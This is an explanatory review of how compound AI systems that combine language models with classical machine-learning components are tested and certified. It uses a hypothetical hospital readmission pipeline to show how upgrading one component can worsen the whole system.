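# Overseeing systems that combine language models with classical machine learning components

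## What are these systems, and what would it mean to certify one?

A compound AI system performs its task with several interacting components, at least two of them learned from data. One common kind combines a large language model, which generates text, with a *classical component*, an older type of learned model such as a logistic regression, a small text classifier, a search ranker or a tree ensemble (many decision trees whose outputs the model adds up or averages). Content platforms run such systems in production, and hospital researchers have built many prototypes. Engineers usually test each component separately, but patients and video uploaders deal only with the assembled system, whose errors may differ from those measured in the separate tests.

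The name is recent. Chen, Ye and Wang (2026), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, trace it to a post on the blog of Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a group at the University of California. The post appeared on 18 February 2024 under the title "The shift from models to compound AI systems", and it pointed to a trend: better performance was coming more and more from systems of parts, and less from single language models. Later papers such as *Compass* (2026) cite it, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. For Chen, Ye and Wang a compound system must contain a language model. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) deals with many copies of one language model whose answers a designer combines. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI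 Systems*, require no language model at all, and their examples reach back to the Viola–Jones face detector of 2001, which ran cheap filters first and spent further effort only on the image regions that passed. (A language model with a calculator attached has just one learned part. Much of the literature would count it; the definition above does not.)

### Why builders mix the two

Money is the plainest reason. In one comparison, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts the cost of a million requests at $7.03 to $10.90 for small fine-tuned classifiers and $463.20 to $2,701.89 for prompted language models. The gap in speed can be even wider. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) sorted news articles into four topics with Naive Bayes, a method that does little more than count which words go with which label. Trained on 10,000 labelled examples,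 it got 89.1% right and took 0.03 milliseconds per article. A language model with 27 billion parameters, given no examples, got 89.0% right and took about 13 seconds per article. The same language model was much more accurate than Naive Bayes at classifying the sentiment of product reviews, 97.8% to 88.2%, so the trade-off depends on the task.

Classical models have also been hard to beat at ranking cases from tables of numbers. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) reviews earlier work in which tree ensembles outperform deep neural networks on typical tabular problems. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports the same result for credit risk, by a small margin (0.940 for a random forest against 0.931 for the best network). Both comparisons are with networks trained on the table itself, not with a prompted language model. *ClinicRealm*, a benchmark of clinical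 prediction, disputes the common assumption that language models generally do worse at such prediction. Better ranking may stop being a reason to combine the two kinds of model before cost does.

The language model gives the system access to text. Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* that facts about a patient's housing, money or family often exist only in free text. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) give a sense of how much is missing from tables in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*. They took 226 passages from hospital notes, chosen because keywords suggested social information, and looked for diagnosis codes recording the same kind of fact. They found such codes within a week of the note for 11 of the 226 passages.

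### Four ways of joining them

A language model's output can become a *feature*, one of the input columns of a classical model. In *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients would die or need the ventilator again within seven days of coming off it. They used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to fill in fields such as cough strength and amount of sputum from respiratory therapists' notes. They turned the answers into numbers and fed these, along with vital signs and laboratory values, to a logistic regression and to boosted trees. The language model is *upstream* and the classical models are *downstream*. The *interface* is the data that passes between them, which has a format, a meaning and a usual distribution of values. Although the format is easy to check,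 the meaning can easily get lost. In Chaiken and colleagues' coding, for example, a note describing normal breath sounds and a note that doesn't mention breath sounds both become 0.

The language model can instead label training data before the system goes live. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at TikTok, where large models label videos offline as breaking a rule or not, and smaller online models train on those labels. The smaller models then judge new uploads without the large ones, having already learned any systematic mistakes in the labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes a lighter version, which uses language model labels only to calibrate the scores of an existing low-compute classifier. This extends measurement from about a million labelled items a day to billions of daily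 views.

Information can also pass in the other direction, with a classical model's output placed in a language model's *prompt*. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) used XGBoost, a common kind of boosted tree ensemble, to estimate each patient's risk of dying in intensive care. They gave GPT-4o the patient's data, the estimated risk, and figures showing how much each input had raised or lowered the estimate. GPT-4o wrote an interpretation with suggested examinations and treatment. The language model receives the risk score as a few characters of text among many others in the prompt.

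Finally, a classical model can act as a *gate* that decides which cases reach the language model. Sada and colleagues had a Naive Bayes model classify every text and passed on only those where the classifier's confidence in its best answer fell below a set level. With one setting, 24% of the news articles went on to the language model. Gravara and colleagues call this a cascade because the classical model answers first, and they reserve the word router for a gate that picks a model before any model has answered. Wang and colleagues also used a gate, but built it from hand-written keyword rules instead of a learned model. With any gate, the language model cannot correct mistakes in cases it never receives.

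### A running example

In a hypothetical hospital system, a language model reads each patient's discharge notes and fills in fields such as "no help at home". A tree ensemble combines these fields with age, past admissions and laboratory results to produce a score between 0 and 1 for the patient's risk of readmission within 30 days. If the score is high, a second language model uses the score and the fields to draft advice for a nurse, such as telephoning the patient on day two or arranging a home visit.

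Each part of the invented system has a real counterpart. "Living alone" is among the 23 categories that Wang and colleagues extracted from discharge summaries and progress notes. They kept it separate from "poor social resources" because many people who live alone have help. The second half is close to the system in *A Holistic Nursing Surveillance Decision Support System for Postoperative Pulmonary Complications* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). There, a small neural network and a random forest score the risk of lung complications after abdominal surgery, and a language model then picks from 12 predefined nursing actions and adds evidence and a rationale. The invented system contains three of the four joins, because the tree ensemble uses features from one language model and both gates and prompts another. It would contain the fourth if the hospital trained the ensemble on labels, such as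 "avoidable readmission", that a language model had assigned.

Now suppose that 1,000 patients go home and 150 of them return within 30 days. That is close to the rate in *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk*, which gives nearly 15% for hospital patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. The hospital has to choose a *threshold*, the score at which the system flags a patient and asks for advice. Here is how two choices might come out:

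| | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 250 | 400 |
| Flagged patients who return | 90 | 126 |
| Sensitivity | 60% (90 of 150) | 84% (126 of 150) |
| Specificity | 81% (690 of 850) | 68% (576 of 850) |
| Precision | 36% (90 of 250) | 32% (126 of 400) |

*Sensitivity*, which many papers call recall, is the share of returning patients that the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of the other patients that it does not flag. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who do return, and it is the figure that the nurse notices. Both columns use the same model, but the lower threshold raises sensitivity and produces more false alarms.

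Accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. Kim and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.811, but roughly eight in ten of their patients had no complication, so always predicting "no complication" would have scored about 0.8. Their precision (0.547) and recall (0.545) are more informative. Precision, however, depends on the base rate. If the model from the left-hand column were used in a hospital where 10% of patients return, with the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would drop from 36% to about 26%. Zhang, Hadfi and Ito (2026) worked with a similar rate, about 10.5% for return to intensive care, in *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment*. They warn of alarm fatigue, in which clinicians who get too many false alarms switch the alerts off.

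The same measures apply to the language model that fills in the fields. It has no numerical threshold, but the wording of its prompt has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues got the highest precision when they required explicit evidence for each category of social circumstance, and the best recall with a liberal prompt that also accepted whatever the context made reasonably likely.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 0.30, for example, about 30% should return. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients, which is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random patient who returns has a higher score than a random patient who does not. Halving every score from a calibrated model would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the scores would no longer be calibrated, and a threshold of 0.30 would flag far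 fewer people. In *Comparative Performance of 3 Analytical Models in Identifying Associated Factors*, three models of combined lung and depressive illness had nearly identical AUROCs on test data (0.658 to 0.665), but only one kept acceptable calibration.

Ordinary training choices can inflate a risk score. Zhang and colleagues trained their neural networks with each returning patient counting about nine times as much as the others, a standard remedy for rare outcomes, and the best thresholds for those networks were then around 0.75. This weighting multiplies the odds by about nine, so a perfectly fitted network would give a score of 0.75 (odds of three to one) to a patient whose true risk is 25% (odds of one to three). This does no harm when the scores are used only to sort patients, because the threshold shifts with them. But if the score were copied into a prompt as "risk: 0.75", it would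 overstate that patient's risk by a factor of three.

The last term is *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a component was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. *Multicenter validation of a machine learning model for predicting intrapartum high fever* gives an example. The model's sensitivity for predicting high fever during labour was 1.00 on test data and 0.25 on external data, though its AUROC fell only from 0.716 to 0.674. In a compound system, a change to another component can also cause the shift. If the hospital replaces its first language model with a newer version that ticks "no help at home" twice as often, the tree ensemble receives a new distribution of inputs from the day of the update, even if the patients are the same.

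### Component tests, system tests and certificates

A *component test* evaluates one component on its own test inputs. For the first language model, that means comparing its fields with those clinicians fill in from the same notes. For the tree ensemble, it means scoring past patients whose records are complete and checked. For the second language model, nurses might rate its drafts for made-up patients whose fields and scores are correct.

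A *system test* evaluates the final output of the assembled system, with each component working from the real outputs of the components before it. The hospital would run actual notes through all three components and judge the resulting advice, including cases where the system gave none because the score was too low. A system test differs from a component test in its inputs. Chaiken and colleagues ran a component test when they checked their language model's fields against 200 notes labelled by hand. They also measured the final predictions on patients they had held back from training, using the fields as the language model had filled them in, including its mistakes. This second evaluation was a system test because it covered both parts of a two-part system that ends in a prediction. If they had used hand-corrected fields with the same regression and patients, it would have been a component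 test.

Neither kind of test is yet a certificate. A *certificate* is a justified statement, not a legal approval, that failures of a stated kind stay below a stated rate under stated conditions. For the invented hospital, the statement might be that the system omits advice that mentions the lack of help for fewer than one in ten of the patients who have no help at home and return within 30 days, as long as the note template, the three model versions and the mix of patients stay as they were during testing. Somebody has to choose which failures to limit. This statement would hold even for a system that sent the same advice about home help to everyone, so a second statement would have to limit false alarms.

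Certifying a compound system would be much easier if testing its components were enough. The hospital's system has three positions with three candidates for each, which gives nine components to test but 27 possible systems, and Gravara and colleagues note that the number of configurations grows combinatorially as builders add parts. The components may also come from different suppliers, who update them at different times. Other branches of engineering use written specifications to help certify assemblies of tested parts, but learned components mostly lack such specifications. The main question is therefore whether a compound system can be certified because every component has passed its own test and, if not, what else is needed.

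## Why can improving one component make the whole system worse?

Builders usually replace a component because a newer version did better when tested on its own. In a compound system, the better version can still make the final output worse, which researchers call *non-monotonic error*.

To see how it happens, take 1,000 patients from the invented hospital. A hundred of them have no help at home, and half of those will return within 30 days. Of the other 900, one in ten will. To keep the sums short, let the tree ensemble use a single input, the field "no help at home", and let the first language model (the extractor) fill it in with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The extractor then flags 90 of the 100 patients without help. It also flags 90 patients who do have help, since that is 10% of 900, so only half of its flags are right. The ensemble's training data show who had the flag and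 who came back, but not who really had help. For the flagged group it therefore learns an average risk:

(90 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.10) ÷ 180 = 0.30

That score is perfectly calibrated.

Now the supplier removes the false positives, which raises specificity to 100% and leaves sensitivity at 90%. Nobody retrains the ensemble. The extractor flags 90 patients, all of them without help, and their true risk is 0.50. The ensemble still scores them at 0.30, because that was the risk among flagged patients in its training data. If the hospital offers a home visit to everyone who scores above 0.40, none of these 90 patients will get one.

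| | Old extractor | New extractor, old ensemble | New extractor, retrained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Score of flagged patients | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| True risk of flagged patients | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Home visits offered (score above 0.40) | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Returns expected from the scores (140 occur) | 140 | 122 | 140 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

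The upgrade worsens calibration, because the score now understates the risk of the patients the hospital is looking for. No patient loses a visit as a result, since nobody scored above 0.40 before the upgrade either. Ranking improves because the flagged group no longer includes people who had help all along, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would record the upgrade as a success.

Retraining the ensemble fixes the problem in this case, but someone has to know that it's needed and run the new extractor over old notes so that the ensemble can learn how much weight to give the new flag.

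### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers at Google described much the same accident in 2015. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues consider an input signal that has been miscalibrated for some time. The model that consumes it has probably fitted itself to the error, so a silent correction has sudden effects. (Technical debt is a programmers' metaphor for the later cost of building something quickly.)

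"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" traces the problem to *entanglement*. A model mixes its inputs, so the weight it gives to one depends on all the others. The paper calls this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to training settings, sampling methods and thresholds as well as inputs. In the hospital example, the ensemble may have relied on age partly because older patients more often live alone and the previous extractor often missed that. After the extractor is upgraded and the ensemble is retrained, some of that weight moves from age to the living-alone field, and patients whose own fields never changed get new scores.

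*Correction cascades* are a second problem. Suppose the cardiology ward notices that the ensemble understates risk for heart failure patients, and trains a small model that takes the score and adds a correction. The dialysis unit then builds its own correction on top of cardiology's. When the ensemble's owners fix the heart failure error, cardiology's model still adds its correction, so the risk comes out too high. Sculley and colleagues call the end state an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any single model harms the system. They recommend training the original model to distinguish the special cases, or building a separate model for them.

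Other people may also use a score without telling anyone. In the hospital, the team that plans beds might find the risk scores in a database and add them up each morning. Sculley and colleagues call such users *undeclared consumers*. After the extractor upgrade, the scores of 1,000 patients add up to 122 expected returns instead of 140, and the team plans too few beds. The people who approved the upgrade had no reason to think about beds. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access, because engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is most convenient.

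Feedback loops are harder to see. In a *direct* loop, a model influences its own future training data. For example, nurses visit the patients with high scores, the visits keep some of them out of hospital, and the next ensemble learns that similar patients are fairly safe. In a *hidden* loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world, with no connection that an engineer could find in the code. Suppose the city's social services decide who gets a home carer using their own model, trained partly on hospital returns. If the hospital's advice works well, its patients return less often, the city's model ranks them lower, and some lose their carers. The hospital's language model then reads notes about patients in worse circumstances.

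Sculley and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen, versioned copy of the old signal during an upgrade until someone has vetted the new one. The hospital would run both extractors and feed the ensemble from the old one during that time. This costs money, and the frozen copy goes stale. Their paper draws on experience with production systems and contains no experiments, so it supports the claim that these problems occur but doesn't show how often.

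### When retraining does not help

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that an update can make an upstream model better on its own test and still make a downstream model worse, even after engineers have retrained the downstream model on the new outputs. The paper calls such an update a *self-defeating improvement*.

Their analysis splits the downstream model's avoidable loss into three parts. Write v for the upstream model and w for the downstream model trained on its outputs. Let L* be the lowest loss that anything could achieve on the task, L₁ the lowest loss that any downstream model could achieve using v's outputs, and L₂ the lowest loss for a downstream model of the permitted type (a linear model, say). Then:

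L(w) − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L(w) − L₂)

The first bracket is the *upstream error*, which comes from what v's outputs leave out. The second is the *approximation error*, which comes from a downstream model that is too simple to use its inputs well. The third is the *estimation error*, which comes from having too few training examples to find the best model of that type. An update to v can lower v's own error while raising any of these three.

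The hospital example can illustrate the first if we change it so that, of the 100 patients without help, 40 cannot manage alone at all (risk 0.80) and 60 more or less cope (risk 0.30). The old extractor ticks the box only for the 40, so its sensitivity is 40%. The new one ticks it for all 100, as the definition of the field requires, and does much better on the component test. But the retrained ensemble can now only give all 100 patients the same score, 0.50, whereas it used to give those 40 a score of 0.80. If the nurses have time for 40 visits, the old system sent them to the 40 patients at highest risk, of whom 32 would return. The new system can only pick 40 of the 100 at random, and on average 20 of those would return. AUROC goes up in this version too, from 0.61 to 0.65.

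Wu, Guo and colleagues tested the idea on a system for detecting cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. The upstream model estimates how far each point shifts between the two images, which gives its distance. The detectors work from the resulting cloud of points. Training the upstream model toward a different target reduced its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. After they retrained the detectors, average precision for cars (a summary of precision across thresholds, out of 100) fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with one type of detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 with another. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the first type.

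The two losses have different likely causes. The new upstream model was better at close range but worse at long range, where most cars are, so its error on cars rose. Pedestrians counted in the evaluation only within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Their loss probably came from training, because the detector also learned from distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. When Wu, Guo and colleagues trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the same upgrade raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20. Perfect distance estimates would have raised the first car detector's score substantially, to 68.06, even though this partial improvement lowered it.

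A downstream model that takes input from two upstream models can also get worse when one of them improves. If the upstream models' errors tend to cancel, correcting one model leaves nothing to offset the other's errors. If the models complement each other, an upgrade that makes one agree more with the other gives the downstream model less information. Sculley and colleagues earlier made the second point about ensembles, which work well as long as their members' errors are uncorrelated.

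Wu, Guo and colleagues propose fixing this by tightening the interface, for example by having classifiers pass on calibrated probabilities, but whether that works depends on the component that receives them. In the first hospital example, the old extractor would pass on "0.5" for a flagged patient instead of a tick, and the new one would pass on "1.0". If the downstream model's predicted risk rises in a straight line with that number, its prediction would go from 0.30 to the correct 0.50 without retraining. But the remedy can fail with a tree ensemble, the most popular kind of tabular model. A tree ensemble splits its inputs at cut-off points learned from the training data, and since that data contained no value above 0.5, it would treat 1.0 exactly like 0.5.

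### Simulating repairs by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured non-monotonic error in a system that wrote captions for photographs. It had three learned components:

- A *visual detector*, a neural network, looked at the image and listed words for what it found, each with a score, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
- A *language model* turned those words into 500 likely captions, without access to the image.
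- A *caption reranker* compared the captions with the image and chose one.

The system predates today's language models. Its middle component was a statistical model of which words tend to follow which, and a current language model would avoid many of its mistakes.

The designers wanted to know which component to improve first. Building better versions of all three would have been slow, so Nushi and colleagues simulated them with paid online workers. Workers first rated the system's captions for 1,000 images. In other tasks, they corrected the output of one component. They added or removed objects and activities on the detector's list, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten. Nushi and colleagues fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the later components on it, and had workers rate the new captions. The most expensive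 round, with corrections to all three components, cost $1,850.

| What workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% | |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% | 20% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% | −1% |
| Detector, both | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The detector did not matter most, although the designers had expected it to. More surprisingly, correct activities alone made the captions slightly worse, and adding them to correct objects also lowered the result. These differences of only 7 and 11 images in 1,000 would be weak evidence on their own, but the cause is visible in individual captions. The language model sometimes could not fit the correct activities into a sensible sentence, and wrote phrases such as a woman "holding an office".

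In the paper's clearest case, the photograph shows a teddy bear with glasses at a keyboard. The detector listed the right words but also "computer", and the caption described a teddy bear sitting on a computer. Workers deleted "computer" and raised the correct words to full confidence. The new caption described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear. In the captions the language model had learned from, people wear glasses and teddy bears don't, so it rated a caption with a person as more likely than an accurate one. The errors in the original list had happened to prevent this mistake.

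Most corrections helped, and the gains from correcting each of the three components separately sum to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 gained by correcting them together. So non-monotonic error was the exception in this system. But it was common enough to make the detector corrections slightly harmful for images whose captions were already satisfactory, which is where users would notice that an upgrade had made the results worse.

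The method is easy to apply at the hospital, because a nurse can read and correct the fields. Feeding the corrected fields to the existing ensemble would reveal the stuck score of 0.30 before the hospital paid for a new extractor. However, the method needs an interface that people can understand, and it simulates a perfect component. A perfect component can have the opposite effect on the system from the slightly better one that a supplier delivers, as happened with the car detectors.

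### Components without specifications

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) argues that improving one component is less likely to make the whole system worse in ordinary software because ordinary components have *specifications*, statements of which output is correct for each input. Learned components mostly don't have them. For example, people use machine learning to write captions because nobody can write down the rule for a good caption.

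Their contrast is a program for tax returns, with one part that computes income, one that computes deductions and one that writes the report. Each output is either right or wrong given its inputs. If all three parts are right, so is the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies with the income part, and fixing it can't introduce an error anywhere else. (It can expose one. If two mistakes happened to cancel, repairing the first makes the final figure wrong. But the second mistake was there already, and the specification identifies it.)

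A learned component has no such standard. Engineers judge it by how well it fits on average, and Kästner and colleagues point out that such averages don't compose. Suppose the language model is 90% accurate at filling in fields and the ensemble ranks patients well from correct fields. We still can't infer how good the final advice will be, because the ensemble was never tested on the wrong 10%. The correct value may also be unclear. Two nurses may disagree about whether a patient whose daughter comes at weekends has help at home, and the ensemble will have learned from whichever answer the extractor usually gave.

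Without specifications, it is also unclear which component is at fault. Kästner and colleagues discuss another of Nushi's captions, which describes a blender sitting on a cake. There was no blender, so the detector was wrong, but it had given the word a low score of 0.57. The language model should have rated a blender on a cake as unlikely, and the reranker should have ranked a caption with such a doubtful word lower. Any of the three could have prevented the error, and none was plainly responsible. Automated blame assignment is still unreliable nine years later. *BLADE* (2026), which traces failures in teams of language model agents, found the faulty agent in 66.8% of cases and the exact faulty step in 57.6%, outperforming the seven methods it was compared with on both measures.

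Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software also has weak and missing specifications, and that it suffers from *feature interactions*, in which separately tested parts misbehave together. In telephone networks, call forwarding and call waiting were both activated by the same call to a busy line. In the blogging software WordPress, a plugin that turns ":]" into a smiling face can mangle the "[:weather:]" tag that another plugin uses. In a smart home, the heating, the fan and the window controller affect one another through the air in the room, an interaction that none of the three programs' specifications covers. On this view, learned components are an extreme case of an old problem. Engineers have coped with it by testing whole systems, isolating parts from each other, and deciding in advance how the system settles conflicts. For instance, when several parts of a self-driving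 car produce different target speeds, the car can always use the lowest.

*Specifications* (2024) is more hopeful, and argues that builders of language model systems could write better specifications. It calls for a clear statement of each task and, separately, everything needed to check a solution. That seems feasible for some fields in the hospital's interface, such as "Number of admissions in the past year", which has a right answer, but "Poor social resources" may never have one.

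### Pipelines of language models

Current language models can account for a teddy bear wearing glasses in a picture. Recent studies still find that improving one component can make a system built from these models worse (non-monotonic error), but nearly all of the systems studied contain only language models and no classical component.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied customer service agents for a simulated shop. The agents made four language model calls in sequence: the first (the *rewriter*) rewrote the customer's request, the second made a plan, the third (the *router*) chose which tool to use, and the fourth wrote the reply. To find the weakest part, they replaced each call's output with a stronger model's answer and reran the rest of the sequence, much as Nushi and colleagues had done with people. This test identified the router as the main source of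 failure. They then added five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's prompt and measured the result with a failure index, on which higher is worse. It averages 1.87 when the agent takes the right first action and 4.69 when it doesn't. The index rose by 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.68 with Qwen3-32B, and barely changed with Llama 4 Scout. Adding the same kind of examples to the rewriter's prompt lowered the index for all three models, by 0.19 to 0.66, although none of these improvements is statistically significant on its own.

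Yoon and Kim suggest that later calls adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, so correcting an earlier call disrupts the later ones. This happened to the hospital's ensemble, but the ensemble had trained on the extractor's errors. No call in this pipeline had trained on another's output, so it is unclear where the adaptation would come from. They call their evidence for this explanation preliminary. Another possibility is that the "corrected" router was no better than the original. The examples changed about 10% of its tool choices, and perhaps many of those changes were for the worse. Replacing the router's output with the correct answer lowered the index by 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini, so the pipeline can benefit from a better router.

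Systems that combine a search component with a language model give more direct evidence about mixed designs. In *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one retriever was worse than a leading rival at finding the right documents for a set of health claims, but led to better answers when each was paired with the same language model. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found that combining improvements to individual parts of a search pipeline gained much less than the sum of their separate gains. The combined system achieved about 28% of that sum, but this is only a rough indication because the configurations didn't match exactly.

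In all these cases some component makes mistakes, but *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports large losses at interfaces where every component may be following its instructions exactly. The study gave mathematics problems to a chain of four calls to the same language model. The first call listed the quantities and the question, the next two set up and solved the problem, and the last gave the answer. In the *strict* version, each call received only the previous call's output, while in the *full* version each also received the original problem. Both versions used the same model, prompts and length limits, so the interfaces account for the difference in accuracy, which the paper calls the decomposition tax.

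Bu and colleagues ran 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on two sets of 200 problems. The largest tax in the main comparison was 40.5 percentage points: Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of one set in the strict version and 55.5% in the full one. In a single call, with no pipeline, it solved 79.5%. Newer models also show the tax, which was 37.0 points for Gemma 4 12B. As a control, the researchers repeated the problem with nearly all its words blanked out. This recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the problem's content explains the gain better than the extra length does.

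A list of quantities is a poor summary of a problem because it omits how the quantities are related. Interfaces that condensed the problem into such a summary lowered scores by 15.2 points on average, compared with 3.9 for those that restated it. In a three-call chain, telling Gemma 3 12B to keep "every relationship stated between" the quantities in its first call reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. A test of the first call alone would have passed the original list, because it followed the instruction given.

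Bu and colleagues also found that repeating information to the wrong call can lower accuracy. They built a chain with one condensing interface in the middle and showed the original problem again to just one call. Gemma 3 12B gained 23.5 points when that call came after the interface, but lost 2.5 points when it came before. On the same problem set, showing the problem again to the earlier call was worse than not repeating it at all for all seven models they tried, by 0.5 to 7 points. On the other set, it was worse for three of the seven. They had also registered a rule for predicting which call would be harmed most, but a sealed test refuted it, and they now advise measuring one call at a time.

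It is unclear how far this carries over to mixed systems. Both problem sets are mathematical, the tax was smaller on the only other task where it could be measured properly, and the study included none of the leading closed models. Still, the hospital's interface condenses much more than a list of quantities does, since it reduces pages of notes to a few ticks. The recommended repair also works for only half of the system. The hospital can show the notes again to the second language model, which drafts the advice, but the tree ensemble can't read them.

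### Local scores that follow the system's result

If component tests measure the wrong thing, one option is to build better ones. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi et al., 2025) does this for compound systems whose parts include prompts, trainable models and numerical settings. For each component, it trains a *local reward function*, a model that scores the component's output by how much it is likely to help the final result.

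To produce training data for the reward function, the method runs the system up to the chosen component, draws two different outputs from that component, and runs the remaining components several times with each. The preferred output is the one that leads to better final results on average. The reward function learns from many such pairs to give the preferred output a higher score. The component can then improve against this score without running the whole system for every attempt.

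Across five systems, for tasks such as product recommendation and medical questions, Optimas beat the best alternative by a reported average of 11.92% in relative terms. The margin is about 10.6% when measured against the highest competing score for each task, including the untuned system's. The comparison also shows that tuning can make a system worse. TextGrad, which rewrites each component's prompt using a language model's criticism, lowered the score of a system for multi-step questions from 33.80 to 24.86, whereas Optimas raised it to 50.48. Most of the components were language models. The closest to classical components were a retriever, for which Optimas tuned the number of passages, and a formula that combined scores using two weights.

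Wu, Sarthi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score the same pairs of outputs, with 20 examples to guide it. It agreed with the system's result 49.52% of the time, no better than chance, while the trained reward functions agreed 77.96% of the time. This was a hard test, because two outputs of one component are often close in quality. But it suggests that testing a component by judging its output, even with a capable model, reveals little about how that output will affect the rest of the system.

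This only partly supports testing components separately, because every local reward comes from runs of the whole system, so the local tests still depend on system tests. The rewards can also become outdated. When one component changes, an output that used to help may begin to hurt, so Optimas has to adapt the reward functions after each accepted update. Under ideal conditions, the procedure is mathematically guaranteed to reach a point where no change to a single component would help, though changing two together still might. Because the local rewards order about one pair in five wrongly, Optimas keeps a change only if the whole system does better on a validation set, which had 20 cases in the experiments. A check of that size can catch a large drop in average quality, but it has about a two in three chance of missing a new failure that affects one case in fifty.

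## What happens when a language model's output feeds a classical model?

The effect depends on whether the classical model is used for *prediction* or *estimation*. A hospital uses it for prediction when it scores each new patient. A hospital deciding whether to pay for carers might use it to estimate how much more often patients without help at home come back. Both uses can involve the same regression on the same fields. Steady errors in those fields do limited harm to predictions, because the classical model learns to discount them, but predictions suffer when the errors change. In estimation, the errors bias the result even if they never change.

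### Prediction with noisy fields

Half of the "no help at home" flags from the hospital's original extractor (90% sensitivity, 90% specificity) were wrong, yet the ensemble's score of 0.30 was correct for the flagged group. The errors only slightly reduced the ensemble's ability to rank patients, lowering its AUROC to 0.62 from the 0.65 it would have had with perfect fields.

Suppose the hospital had instead trained the ensemble on fields that nurses had checked. The ensemble would have learned the true risks, 0.50 without help and 0.10 with it, and passed a component test on checked records. Once connected to the extractor, it would give all 180 flagged patients a score of 0.50, although their real risk is 0.30. It would predict 172 returns per 1,000 patients when 140 occur. So for prediction, it is better to train the ensemble on the noisy fields it will receive than on correct ones.

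The discount can also become wrong even if the extractor doesn't change. Suppose another hospital adopts the system, and 300 of its 1,000 patients have no help at home instead of 100. The extractor flags 270 of them, plus 70 patients who do have help, so its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the component test. The flagged patients' risk is now 0.42, but the ensemble still scores them at 0.30.

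Some builders rely on this tolerance of errors. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) had one language model propose about 90 fields at a time, such as how much detail a book review contains. A cheaper model filled them in for 60,000 to 80,000 rows, and a selection procedure kept up to ten fields that most improved a boosted tree model's AUROC. On all three datasets (crowdfunding projects, book reviews and programming questions), the fields helped even when the tree model already had word frequencies and a standard numerical representation of the text. Because the procedure selects fields for their usefulness, it can keep a field that the cheaper model fills in wrongly but consistently.

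### How much the fields change with the model

Builders often replace the language model in a system, and the new model can make quite different errors. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) ran two sizes of one model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, on discharge summaries from a US hospital. Murin used three differently worded prompts to request the same fields, including the main reason for admission, which the model had to pick from 47 categories. Random sampling was off, so chance variation does not explain the differences in the answers.

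In a set of 1,500 notes, switching models while keeping the same prompt changed the main reason assigned to 46% to 48% of the notes. Rewording the prompt changed it for about one note in eight with the larger model, and for 26% to 32% with the smaller one.

These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since Murin had no correct answers to compare with and two prompts can agree on a wrong category. Comparing a small model with a large one probably also overstates the effect of a routine version update. But even if every change were an improvement, a downstream ensemble would be affected because the mix of tags would change. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one reduced the share of tags in catch-all categories from 44% to 26% and raised the share for fractures from 0.3% to 2.9%.

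Murin also extracted 17 fields with three possible values: yes, no and not documented. Of the disagreements between prompts, 69% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". This makes Chaiken and colleagues' coding, which recorded both normal and unmentioned breath sounds as 0, look more reasonable, because a language model may not be able to distinguish the two reliably. The field closest to "no help at home" had too few "yes" answers to judge, since at least one of the two models gave fewer than ten in total across three prompts and 1,500 notes.

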